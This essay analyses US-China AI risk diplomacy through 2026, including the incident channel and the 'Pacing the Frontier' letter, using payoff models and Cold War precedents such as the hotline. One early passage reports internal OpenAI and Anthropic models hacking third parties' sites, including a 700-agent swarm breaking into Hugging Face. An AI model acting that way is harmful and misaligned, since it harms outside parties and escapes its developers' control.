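# AI Risk Reduction Between the United States and China: Measures That Survive Cheating and Limits That Must Be Verified

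## What the United States and China have agreed on AI so far

The United States and China develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since November 2023 their governments have discussed, with long gaps, how to reduce the dangers. Some promises they could make are safe for one country to keep even if the other breaks them, but others are not. If the two governments set up a line for reporting AI accidents and one never uses it, the other has lost only some staff time. If both promise to cap the size of the computing jobs that produce new AI systems and one secretly runs bigger jobs, the government that kept its promise has held back its own technology while its rival pulled ahead, and it may find out too late to catch up. A cap is therefore worth agreeing to only if each side can check on the other. Much of the argument over AI diplomacy is about which proposals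 resemble the reporting line, which resemble the cap, and whether anyone could check a cap in practice.

### Some terms, and the risks the two countries share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers train a model by using software to adjust its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well on its training data. Inference means running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task. Both training and inference use compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. In practice, a cap on training runs would limit the compute a developer may use to train one model.

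Whoever holds a model's weights can run the model or modify it. The leading American companies mostly keep their weights private and sell access. Several Chinese companies publish theirs as open-weight models, which anyone can download. A developer cannot take back a published model the way it could withdraw an ordinary product.

Some of the dangers cross borders. Terrorists or criminals could use a capable model to attack computer networks or to help make a biological weapon, wherever its developer is. Developers could also lose control of a system, and there is already some evidence of this. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked third parties' sites, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust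 deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents broke into one of the victims, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI. The remaining danger is military. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned before the May 2026 summit that one country could misread another's malfunctioning AI as a deliberate attack. Her remarks appear in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter survey of Chinese opinion.

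### Geneva, and two years without talks

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. The American account of the agreement emphasized the risks of advanced AI, while the Chinese account listed AI beside counter-narcotics as a topic for cooperation (Carnegie Endowment, 2023).

American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss AI, a meeting described in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, which included officials who work on AI safety and critical technologies. The Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the other delegation, with support from technical agencies. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the meeting largely as a way to steady the wider relationship, much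 as it had used climate talks, whereas Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risk. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on AI chips. Both sides called the talks constructive, but they issued no joint statement and started no joint project.

The only result came that November in Lima, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks. Geopolitechs describes the Trump administration as lukewarm about reviving them and more interested in bargaining over chips and export controls. That explains the absence of talks in 2025 better than in the second half of 2024, when Biden was still in office. The quarrels at Geneva and the lack of an agreed task for a second round probably contributed.

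### The Beijing summit, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the two presidents had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House made no matching announcement at the time, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent discussed the subject in television interviews, which Geopolitechs transcribed. Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump answered "That could be", said guardrails were hard to discuss between competitors, and then said he wanted some. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models.

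Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* pointed out that China had not confirmed this timetable. The talks took about four months to begin.

### What both governments put in writing in September

Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Afterwards he told reporters that the two countries had set up the AI dialogue, that they might meet again in two months, and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Lim and Kok report that he did not explain how the system would work. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the meeting the first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism". Diplomats and security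 officials had led the Geneva talks, but economic officials ran the new talks alongside tariff negotiations. The arrangement means senior officials discuss AI regularly, but a breakdown over trade could presumably halt the AI talks too.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. On the morning of the 24th, Trump posted that he wanted to leave "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI, "exactly where it is", and that China wanted the same. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compared the two remarks with Bessent's proposal and concluded that the administration's public posture and private diplomacy did not fully match.

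On 26 September both governments published outcomes. The Chinese list, available in full as China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has AI as item seven, just ahead of the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta. The item has three parts:

- a regular dialogue in which the two sides discuss the dangers and the benefits of AI
- a next exchange in November 2026
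- "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents"

In a separate paragraph that does not mention AI, the two militaries agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

The White House used a different name, the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two leaders had also agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese text kept "AI" throughout. The difference may be only branding, but it could matter later because neither government has published a definition, and an incident with a fairly ordinary system might fall under one label but not the other.

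These are the firmest commitments on record, but they are modest. Each government has promised to talk and to set up a means of sending warnings. Neither has promised to refrain from training, releasing or deploying anything. Everything the two governments have jointly written down about AI in 2026 resembles the reporting line in the opening examples. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the notification system does not require the two sides to trust each other first.

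### November: a missing round and a reported understanding

Bessent said in a later speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel would let either side promptly warn the other about serious AI incidents. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported the remarks on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He also expected the American side to raise checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary included neither topic, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to the same article, the governments had not settled who would staff the channel, which incidents would qualify, or what either side should do after an alert.

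It is unclear whether the promised November round took place. On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there had been conversations "at a technical level" but nothing to announce, and called the matter "still a work in progress" (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes reported that the governments had still not named a date. The technical conversations may have been the round, or the presidents' meeting may have taken its place. As of early December, no outcome had been published that would settle the question.

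Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the meeting was their third of the year and lasted an hour. In public, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A weaker source, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026), reports that the two agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, but it does not name any of the guardrails.

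The most specific claim about Shenzhen came a day later, when Bessent spoke about military AI on CNBC. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing two different promises: that humans should be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing a target or a defensive battery firing at an incoming missile, while the second could leave both to machines as long as a person had ordered the operation. Bessent did not say which version the presidents had accepted.

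The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne cites only Bessent's interview as evidence of the agreement, and no written text. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) said in its headline that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. For now, the evidence for it is one cabinet member's account of a conversation. The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could confirm the agreement in writing.

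Sorted by how firm the evidence is, the record for 2026 looks like this:

| Item | Status in early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Agreed | Written statements by both governments |
| Channel for AI incidents | Agreed, with no public operating rules | Written statements by both governments |
| Checks before release; human authority over consequential decisions | Proposed by the United States as topics | Bessent's account of the agenda |
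| AI companies "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks | Proposed by the United States | A Reuters report that the Center for American Progress quotes |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Reported | Press accounts of Shenzhen |
| Humans involved in military decisions | Reported | Bessent's television interview |

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

That record includes no limit on AI development itself. The best-known call to prepare for one came from employees of the leading AI companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter addressed in effect to the American government, in late July 2026. The letter had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), and more than 1,300 by September. The signers include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI,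 Meta AI and Thinking Machines. OpenAI and Anthropic later endorsed it as companies.

The signers' argument starts with automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The leading companies believe they may be close to it. If progress then outpaces people's ability to understand or control the results, society may want more time. But each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist. The letter's one request is that the United States support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

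In the joint text, the signers ask only for the means to slow AI development, but some coverage overstated the request. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN report carried by ABC11, described them as urging the government to slow development itself. Some signers do call for that in their personal comments; Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". A country could pay for research on tools for slowing down without giving up any of its lead, whatever its rival did. If it used those tools to hold back its own companies, it could lose some of that lead unless its rival slowed down too.

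The letter does not specify whether pacing would apply to compute, to the use of AI in research or to the release of models. It does not set a speed or a trigger, say who would decide, or mention China. According to the Center for American Progress, Anthropic has since added the condition that a mechanism for coordinated pacing should be "verifiable". Amodei addressed the UN Security Council in September, and Roytburg reports that he wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's commitments, and then build a global alert system.

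The Trump administration has not publicly taken up pacing. Bessent dismissed the idea of a pause at an event on 8 September, twelve days before he met He Lifeng: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

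## How to tell whether a measure survives cheating

When Bessent ruled out a pause, his reason was that China would not join one. That would be a good reason to refuse some measures and no reason to refuse others. Take a government deciding whether to act against some AI risk, for instance by testing models before release or by capping training runs, while a rival government faces the same decision. There are four possible outcomes. The first government can score each one by how much better or worse off it would be than if neither side acted:

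- 0 if neither government acts
- R if both act
- S if it acts alone
- T if only the rival acts

The letters are game theory's usual ones, short for reward, sucker's payoff and temptation. If the rival does nothing, acting pays when S is above 0. If the rival acts, joining in pays when R is above T. The two comparisons together give four cases:

| Case | If the rival does nothing | If the rival acts | The usual difficulty |
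|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional measure | Acting pays (S above 0) | Acting pays (R above T) | Little, once each side sees its own interest |
| Assurance measure | Acting alone loses (S below 0) | Acting pays (R above T) | Each holds back for fear that the other will |
| Burden-sharing | Acting pays (S above 0) | Free-riding pays more (T above R) | Each waits for the other to pay |
| Conditional limit | Acting alone loses (S below 0) | Cheating pays more (T above R), though R is above 0 | Each cheats, or refuses to sign for fear of a cheat |

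A measure survives cheating when S is above 0, meaning that a government that keeps its word while the other cheats is still better off than if neither had acted. S is above 0 for both unconditional measures and burden-sharing, although in burden-sharing the government that acts alone would rather have been the free-rider.

In *Why Nations Cooperate*, which reprints his 1982 article on why states accept international rules, Stein (1990) calls the unconditional case a no-conflict situation. Each government does what the other wants for its own reasons, so neither needs an agreement. His examples include disaster relief. The economist Thomas Schelling described a military version in a 1960 essay, reprinted as Schelling (2005), *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*. The United States could design its nuclear forces to survive a surprise attack, so that it would not have to fire early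 in a crisis. He thought this worth doing alone, but worth more if the Soviet Union did the same, since each side would then have less reason to fear a first strike.

Assurance measures are harder. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates them with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. No hunter gains by leaving while the others stay, but one who suspects that another is about to leave has a reason to leave first. Stein expects governments that know each other's preferences to settle on the outcome they both like best, with at most a treaty to confirm it, as with the extradition of criminals. Jervis is less sure, because suspicion on one side increases suspicion on the other and no government can bind its successors. Jervis's view seems the better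 guide for two countries that know little about each other's AI programmes.

The line for reporting AI accidents is, strictly, an assurance measure, because a country that staffs its end alone takes a small loss. If that loss is 0.1 and a working line brings a net gain of 3, setting one up is worthwhile as long as the chance that the rival will use it is above about 3 percent. Even one-sided use might be worthwhile, because promptly warning the rival that one's own system has malfunctioned makes retaliation less likely, whether or not the rival ever does the same.

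Burden-sharing is a game of Chicken. Suppose both countries rely on the same piece of software, and fixing a flaw in it costs 2 and is worth 3 to each. If they split the work, each gets 2. If one does it all, it gets 1 and the other gets 3. Jervis points out that in Chicken, the side that can convincingly threaten to do nothing leaves the work to the other. The dispute is then over who does the work, and an inspector would be of limited help.

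The conditional limit is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with 0 when they could have had R. Trust does not solve this, because even a government certain of its rival's compliance would gain by cheating, since T is above R. Stein therefore argues that states making such an agreement must define cheating explicitly, make sure they can observe it, and agree on monitoring procedures. Verification helps by making T hard to obtain. If the rival is likely to discover a violation quickly and would respond by dropping its own restraint, a government considering cheating is choosing between R and something close to 0.

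Leaving out one of the four outcomes can easily lead to the wrong answer. Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and in that comparison building was the better choice. He did not mention the case in which neither built. Bessent's remark about a pause has a similar gap. He may well be right that China would not pause, but that leaves open whether a pause that both countries kept would be worth having, and so whether it would be worth finding out how to verify one.

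### A worked example: testing before release

The case a measure falls into can depend on a single number. Suppose, purely for illustration, that testing its own models before release costs a country 1 in staff and computing, and reduces the risk from those models by an amount worth 3. The rival's testing is worth 2 to it, because an accident abroad can do harm at home. A country that tests alone also suffers a competitive loss, d, since its rival releases models sooner, and the rival gains the same amount. If both test, these competitive effects cancel out. The payoffs are then:

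- S = 3 − 1 − d = 2 − d
- R = 3 − 1 + 2 = 4
- T = 2 + d

| | Small competitive loss (d = 0.5) | Large competitive loss (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| S, testing alone | 1.5 | −1 |
| R, both testing | 4 | 4 |
| T, only the rival testing | 2.5 | 5 |
| Case | Unconditional measure | Conditional limit |

When d is 0.5, the government should test whatever its rival does. Testing gets it 1.5 instead of 0 if the rival does not test, and 4 instead of 2.5 if the rival does. When d is 3, it should not test whatever its rival does, but if both governments reason this way, each gets 0 when it could have had 4. The tests are the same in both columns, but the governments need a way to check on each other only in the right-hand column, where d is 3.

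The switch comes when d reaches 2, the net value of the tests to the country that runs them. Both comparisons flip at that point because, in this example, testing changes a government's own score by 2 − d whatever the rival does. For the same reason, the example yields only two of the four cases. An assurance measure needs an extra benefit that the two sides can get only together. Suppose d is 3, but if both countries run the same tests they can compare results, which is worth a further 2 to each. R rises to 6, above T, while S stays at −1. Neither government would now want to abandon testing while the other kept to it, but each would start only if it thought the other was more likely than not to test.

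Much therefore depends on what determines d. A two-day test probably sets a developer back little even in a close race, but a test that holds back a model for three months might make the developer lose the lead. Jervis lists several ways to make cooperation more likely, including reducing what a state loses when the other side exploits it and reducing what the exploiter gains. Cutting d does both. Faster tests, or customers who will pay more for a tested model, could turn a conditional limit into an unconditional measure without inspections.

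### What "mutually beneficial" and "unverifiable" leave out

R is 4 in both columns of the table, so someone proposing mutual testing could truthfully call it mutually beneficial in either case. A government would learn from this only that R is above 0. A cap on training runs could also benefit both countries if both kept to it, perhaps by far more than an accident line would. A government needs to know S to judge whether it is safe to go first, and its rival's R and T to judge whether the rival will be tempted to cheat.

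Calling a measure "unverifiable" can mislead in the opposite direction, by leading a government to reject a measure that would benefit it anyway. When d is 0.5, a government gains 1.5 by testing even if it has no idea whether its rival is testing. If it refuses to test until it can inspect the rival's laboratories, it gives up that gain and gets nothing in return. Schelling made the general point about the Cold War when he wrote that the two sides' common interest in avoiding an accidental war "does not depend on trust and good faith".

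Even conditional limits sometimes hold without formal inspection. Schelling was writing during a pause in nuclear testing that had no signed agreement and gave neither side inspection rights. He thought both sides were probably keeping to it, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise, because each expected the other to resume testing if it did. In a repeated game like this, a side that cheats risks losing the benefits of all later rounds. Jervis adds that two sides can break one large exchange into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm and each side can see what the other did before going further.

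Stein doubts that repetition does much to sustain cooperation on high-stakes security problems. The players must expect the game to go on indefinitely, which a state that fears for its survival cannot assume, and they must be able to withstand being cheated in one round. Both doubts apply to a cap on frontier training if one undetected violation could produce a decisive lead. They are much weaker where a violation would be visible and do little damage.

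### What moves a measure from one case to another

The scores so far count only what a government gets for itself. It may also care what its rival gets, which can invalidate the calculation. Stein finds that in the extreme case, where each side cares only about the gap between their scores, their common interests disappear. In the testing example with d at 0.5, mutual testing would then be worth 4 − 4 = 0, and testing alone would be worth 1.5 − 2.5 = −1.

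Most governments presumably fall somewhere between the two extremes. The table shows what happens as a government subtracts a larger share of its rival's gains from its own:

| Share of the rival's gain that the government subtracts | S | R | T | Case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Unconditional measure |
| 80 percent | −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 | Conditional limit |
| All | −1 | 0 | 1 | No agreement worth having |

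Testing stops being unconditional once the share passes 60 percent. But most of what the rival gains from the first country's tests is protection from accidents, so this way of counting assumes, strangely, that a government would regard fewer disasters reaching the other country's population as bad news. A government more plausibly resents only the competitive gain. If it counts each unit of d that the rival gains as a further loss to itself, and does not mind the rival being safer, testing alone still benefits it as long as d is below 1. Relative gains are therefore a serious obstacle to measures that shift military or commercial strength, but a fairly weak objection to measures that mostly prevent accidents.

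Two governments may also value the same measure differently. Jervis compares Britain and France after the First World War. France saw Germany as more of a threat and was willing to give up more for security, so the two allies followed different policies towards Germany. Suppose one government believes testing cuts the risk from its own models by 3, as before, while the other puts the figure at 1. With d at 0.5, the more worried government still gains by testing whatever the other does. The less worried one has an S of −0.5, an R of 2 and a T of 2.5, so for it the same measure is a conditional limit. The first will probably test and the second will not. Stein describes this as an outcome that leaves one side aggrieved, and he expects it to lead to no agreement because the satisfied side has no reason to change anything.

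The aggrieved government would still be foolish to stop testing out of irritation, because that would take it from 1.5 to 0. It would do better to change its rival's estimate. If the second government came to believe that testing cut its own risk by more than 1.5, it would start testing in its own interest. Evidence about the danger can therefore persuade a government to test when bargaining cannot, at least where the disagreement is about facts.

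Where the difference lies in the countries' circumstances, bargaining over a package of measures may work better. Schelling warned that once negotiators have narrowed an arms-control measure enough to analyse it properly, it may favour one side too heavily for the other to accept. He suggested combining several measures so that their biases cancel out. For AI, the drawback is that the riskiest measure in a package could bring down the others. If a government ties pre-release testing to a cap on training and the cap collapses, it may lose the testing as well.

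Nobody can measure d in advance, either, and officials may disagree about it even when they agree about the rival. Jervis gives the example of the American argument over the hydrogen bomb, which was about how bad S would be. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin that a Soviet lead would not endanger it, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly mean catastrophe.

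Suppose officials think d is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. Testing alone is then worth only 0.25 on average, with an even chance of losing 1. If payoffs build up evenly and the government can tell a tenth of the way through which case it is in, it can stop in the bad case after losing 0.1 instead of 1, which raises the average to 0.7. A government can therefore treat a reversible step as nearly unconditional even when it is unsure of the payoffs. It would be rash to reason this way about something it could not reverse, such as releasing a model's weights or falling behind in automated AI research if a lead there compounds.

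### Is an agreement to do what each side would do anyway empty?

If both governments would gain by testing regardless, one could fairly ask why they need an agreement. The best version of this objection comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). The paper replied to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and his co-authors suspected that states mostly keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that are easy to keep.

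They give the example of a school board member who hears two orchestras make equally few mistakes, although one has had its rehearsals cut, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestra with fewer rehearsals may be playing easier pieces, so she needs to know how difficult the music was. For a treaty, the equivalent of difficulty is what the three authors call depth of cooperation, which is how far the treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

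They also model two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefits of the treaty. A 5 percent cut holds if each country can answer cheating with two periods of retaliation, but even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. Their historical evidence suggests a similar pattern. SALT II, the 1979 arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious and had the worst compliance record. Two American aircraft carriers exceeded the 33,000-ton limit by about 3,000 tons, and Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

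On this definition, an agreement to take unconditional measures has a depth of zero. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons in a similar way. Neither country made its own policy of human control depend on the other's, and the two sides negotiated only when and how to announce it. The paper offers this as a model for future understandings, though a sceptic could say that the statement only publicised policies each country would have held anyway.

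Information has value even when nobody changes policy in return for it. Schelling imagined two sides that each feel secure as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. Both can stop at a modest number if each knows how many the other has, but if neither knows, each may build without limit to be safe. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan 2026), which recommends that the two countries pursue safety "in parallel", similarly argues that leaders with no information about the other side's AI testing will assume it is doing none. That assumption could lead a government to overestimate d and drop tests it would have been better off keeping.

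The two sides may also need to choose a common procedure. Stein calls situations like this dilemmas of common aversions. The parties disagree about which arrangement is best, or do not care, but all want to avoid having none. His example is international aviation, where pilots and controllers who share no other language can fall back on English. Such an agreement enforces itself, because a pilot who secretly ignored it would endanger his own aircraft. A government that dislikes the arrangement complains openly and tries to change it. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, argues that scholars had wrongly treated the prisoner's dilemma as the only cooperation problem, when coordination problems have very different properties.

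Much of the unfinished work on the US-China incident channel is coordination in this sense. The governments may disagree about the operating rules, but once they have agreed on a message format, for example, neither gains by secretly using a different one. Two governments could each have an excellent procedure and still fail to reach each other. Schelling thought it was worth arranging before any nuclear accident who would contact whom and what evidence each side would want to see.

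An agreement can also reassure. That is its purpose for an assurance measure, since each side is willing to act and needs only some confidence that the other will. A public commitment adds a little to that confidence, but it is weak evidence when promises are easy to make and a side that acts alone could lose a lot. Jervis thinks inspection is useful here too, because it relieves immediate worries and gives warning if the other side starts to change its mind. A government may therefore reasonably want some checks on a measure that neither side would currently gain by breaking.

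The remaining reason is domestic politics. Governments often fail to do what is in their country's interest, though the objection assumes they already do it. The companies that would bear the cost of testing may lobby against it, or a ministry may not have considered the matter. An official who wants a testing programme can point to the president's commitment, and a successor who wants to cancel it has to do so in public. Schelling hoped that arms control designed to fit national military policy would win support from the armed services. In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), which Jervis quotes in a later essay, Schelling and Morton Halperin argued that almost every aim of arms control was also "a continuing urgent objective of national military strategy". How often agreements change domestic decisions is harder to establish than this reasoning suggests.

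Downs and his co-authors could accept all of this. They say that nothing is wrong with shallow agreements, but they object to the lesson people draw from them. When d is 3, a message format will not get two governments from 0 to 4. Ten years of perfect compliance with an accident line also would not be much evidence that either government would keep a secret cap on training, because neither would have gained anything by breaking the accident line.

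## Cold War measures that did not depend on inspection

The United States and the Soviet Union did not let each other's inspectors examine their nuclear missiles until 1988. For most of the Cold War, they therefore had to judge each step to reduce the danger of war without such inspections. Several steps were worth taking anyway, for reasons that fit the payoffs set out above. The 1991 withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons is harder to classify, and Washington and Moscow have argued about it ever since.

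### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that stops anyone without the right code from arming a nuclear weapon. By 1962 the United States had stationed thousands of nuclear weapons in Europe, some of them on allied aircraft and missiles with only a few American guards. Officials worried that an allied officer or a frightened soldier might use one without the president's permission. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the military to fit locks to the weapons in Europe. *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160*, from The President and the Bomb, contains the order and the crash programme that Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up to carry it out.

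This measure was unconditional, because the locks made an American weapon less likely to start a war nobody in Washington had ordered, whatever the Soviet Union did about its own weapons. The locks cost money, and there was a chance that one would fail, or a code not arrive, when the weapon was needed. The military adopted them slowly. According to doc.surf's *Permissive action link*, an unsigned encyclopedia article and so a weak source, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger found in 1974 that various short-range weapons still had none. If that is right, the delay of more than a decade came from inside the American government, not from Soviet behaviour.

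Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks too. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described American safeguards, including the new locks, in a public speech in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The administration disclosed that the locks existed and what they were for, but kept the designs secret because they could have shown an enemy how to get around the locks, and perhaps something about the weapons themselves.

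The United States was a likely target of any unauthorised Soviet launch, so it stood to gain if Moscow copied the idea of putting locks on nuclear weapons and lost very little if Moscow ignored it. If the Soviet government had falsely claimed to have installed locks, Americans would have been in roughly the same danger as before. A reasonable objection is that a government that trusts its locks may feel free to hand weapons out to more units or keep more of them ready to fire. The Soviet Union kept many of its warheads apart from their launchers in the early 1960s, and good locks might have removed a reason for doing so. The overall effect was still probably favourable, but a safety measure can change how a rival handles the weapons it makes safer.

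It is hard to tell whether the American disclosure changed anything. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to tighten control and might well have built better controls without hearing about the American ones. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Fidel Castro urged them to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if American forces invaded Cuba. *Warsaw Pact*, a history of the alliance's nuclear planning, finds that the crisis strengthened Moscow's determination to keep all nuclear operations under strict central command.

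Sharing the details that Washington had withheld from Moscow became an issue again in the 1990s, when the Clinton administration reportedly turned down a Chinese request for help with similar locks because it feared revealing too much about American weapon design. The United States could tell a rival about the idea of a lock with little risk, but the rival might misuse the engineering.

### The hotline and the accidents agreement

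One of Khrushchev's letters to Kennedy during the Cuban crisis took about twelve hours to arrive and be decoded. The *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), which the two governments signed on 20 June 1963, created the hotline. Each government was to run the equipment on its own territory, keep it working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its leader. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the American negotiators wanted to reserve the hotline for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for ordinary diplomacy. Kennedy (1963) called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped broader measures would follow.

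Like the AI accident line, the hotline was strictly an assurance measure, and a side that acted alone lost very little. Deception was somewhat more dangerous, because a leader who believed a false message might hold back when he should have acted. But neither government had promised to believe the messages it received, and each could check them against its own intelligence.

Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* records that Washington and Moscow first used the line in 1967, during the Six-Day War. After Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American aircraft heading for the area were going to investigate. The message helped the United States whether or not the Soviet Union sent similar ones, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have mistaken the flights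 for an intervention in the war. Two days later, Kosygin also used the line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting.

The governments modernised the hotline in 1971, 1984 and 1988, according to the official commentary printed with the *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link*, and it was still in force in January 2020. They also widened its use. In October 2016, Russia Matters notes, Barack Obama used it to warn Vladimir Putin against using hackers to disrupt the American election. The hotline's long life is decent evidence that both sides thought it worth its small cost, but much weaker evidence that it prevented a war, because nobody knows what Johnson and Kosygin would have done in 1967 with slower messages.

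The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents grew out of the same negotiations that produced the first limits on long-range missiles. The State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* describes the worry behind it: a malfunction, a human error, a misread incident or an unauthorised act could set off a nuclear war despite elaborate precautions. PNND, a network of legislators working on nuclear disarmament, lists three promises:

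- Each government would maintain and improve its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, as it judged necessary.
- Each would notify the other at once if a risk of nuclear war arose from an incident such as an unexplained possible detonation or unidentified objects on its warning systems.
- Each would give advance notice of planned missile launches that went beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

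The first promise required nothing of either government, since each decided for itself what was necessary, so it has no depth in the sense Downs et al. use. The other two are also nearly unconditional. A government about to test a missile in its rival's direction has good reason to announce it, whatever the rival does about its own tests, because the rival might otherwise mistake the test for an attack. The announcement gives up a little secrecy. Cheating would mostly have meant hiding an embarrassing accident, and a government that hid one would have risked having it mistaken for an attack too.

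The agreement could not stop false alarms. In November 1979 a training program made American warning computers display a large Soviet missile attack, and Leonid Brezhnev complained privately to President Carter about it. The public record is too limited to show how often notices under the agreement prevented misunderstandings. But the agreement did list the kinds of event that called for a warning, which the United States and China had not publicly done for their AI channel by mid-November 2026.

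### Warships at close range

American and Soviet warships followed each other around for much of the 1960s. Captains cut across the bows of rival ships, pointed guns at them and disrupted landings on aircraft carriers. In May 1967 an American destroyer, the *Walker*, collided with Soviet ships twice in two days. The two navies then negotiated the Incidents at Sea Agreement, and their governments signed it in Moscow in May 1972.

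Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, summarises the agreement's main rules. Ships had to stay well clear of each other to prevent collisions, and they could not hinder the other side's formations or conduct manoeuvres in busy shipping lanes with recognised traffic schemes. Ships on surveillance also had to keep far enough away to avoid a collision. The agreement banned mock attacks, such as aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. It set no fixed minimum distance, so a captain could still follow a rival closely if he did it safely.

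If only one navy had kept these rules, it would have had fewer collisions, but it would also have had to give way to ships trying to break up its exercises. If both kept them, each could run its exercises undisturbed. Most officers presumably preferred that to harassing an opponent that kept the rules, which would make the agreement an assurance measure. A captain under orders to disrupt a particular carrier might have preferred the harassment, and for him the agreement was a small conditional limit.

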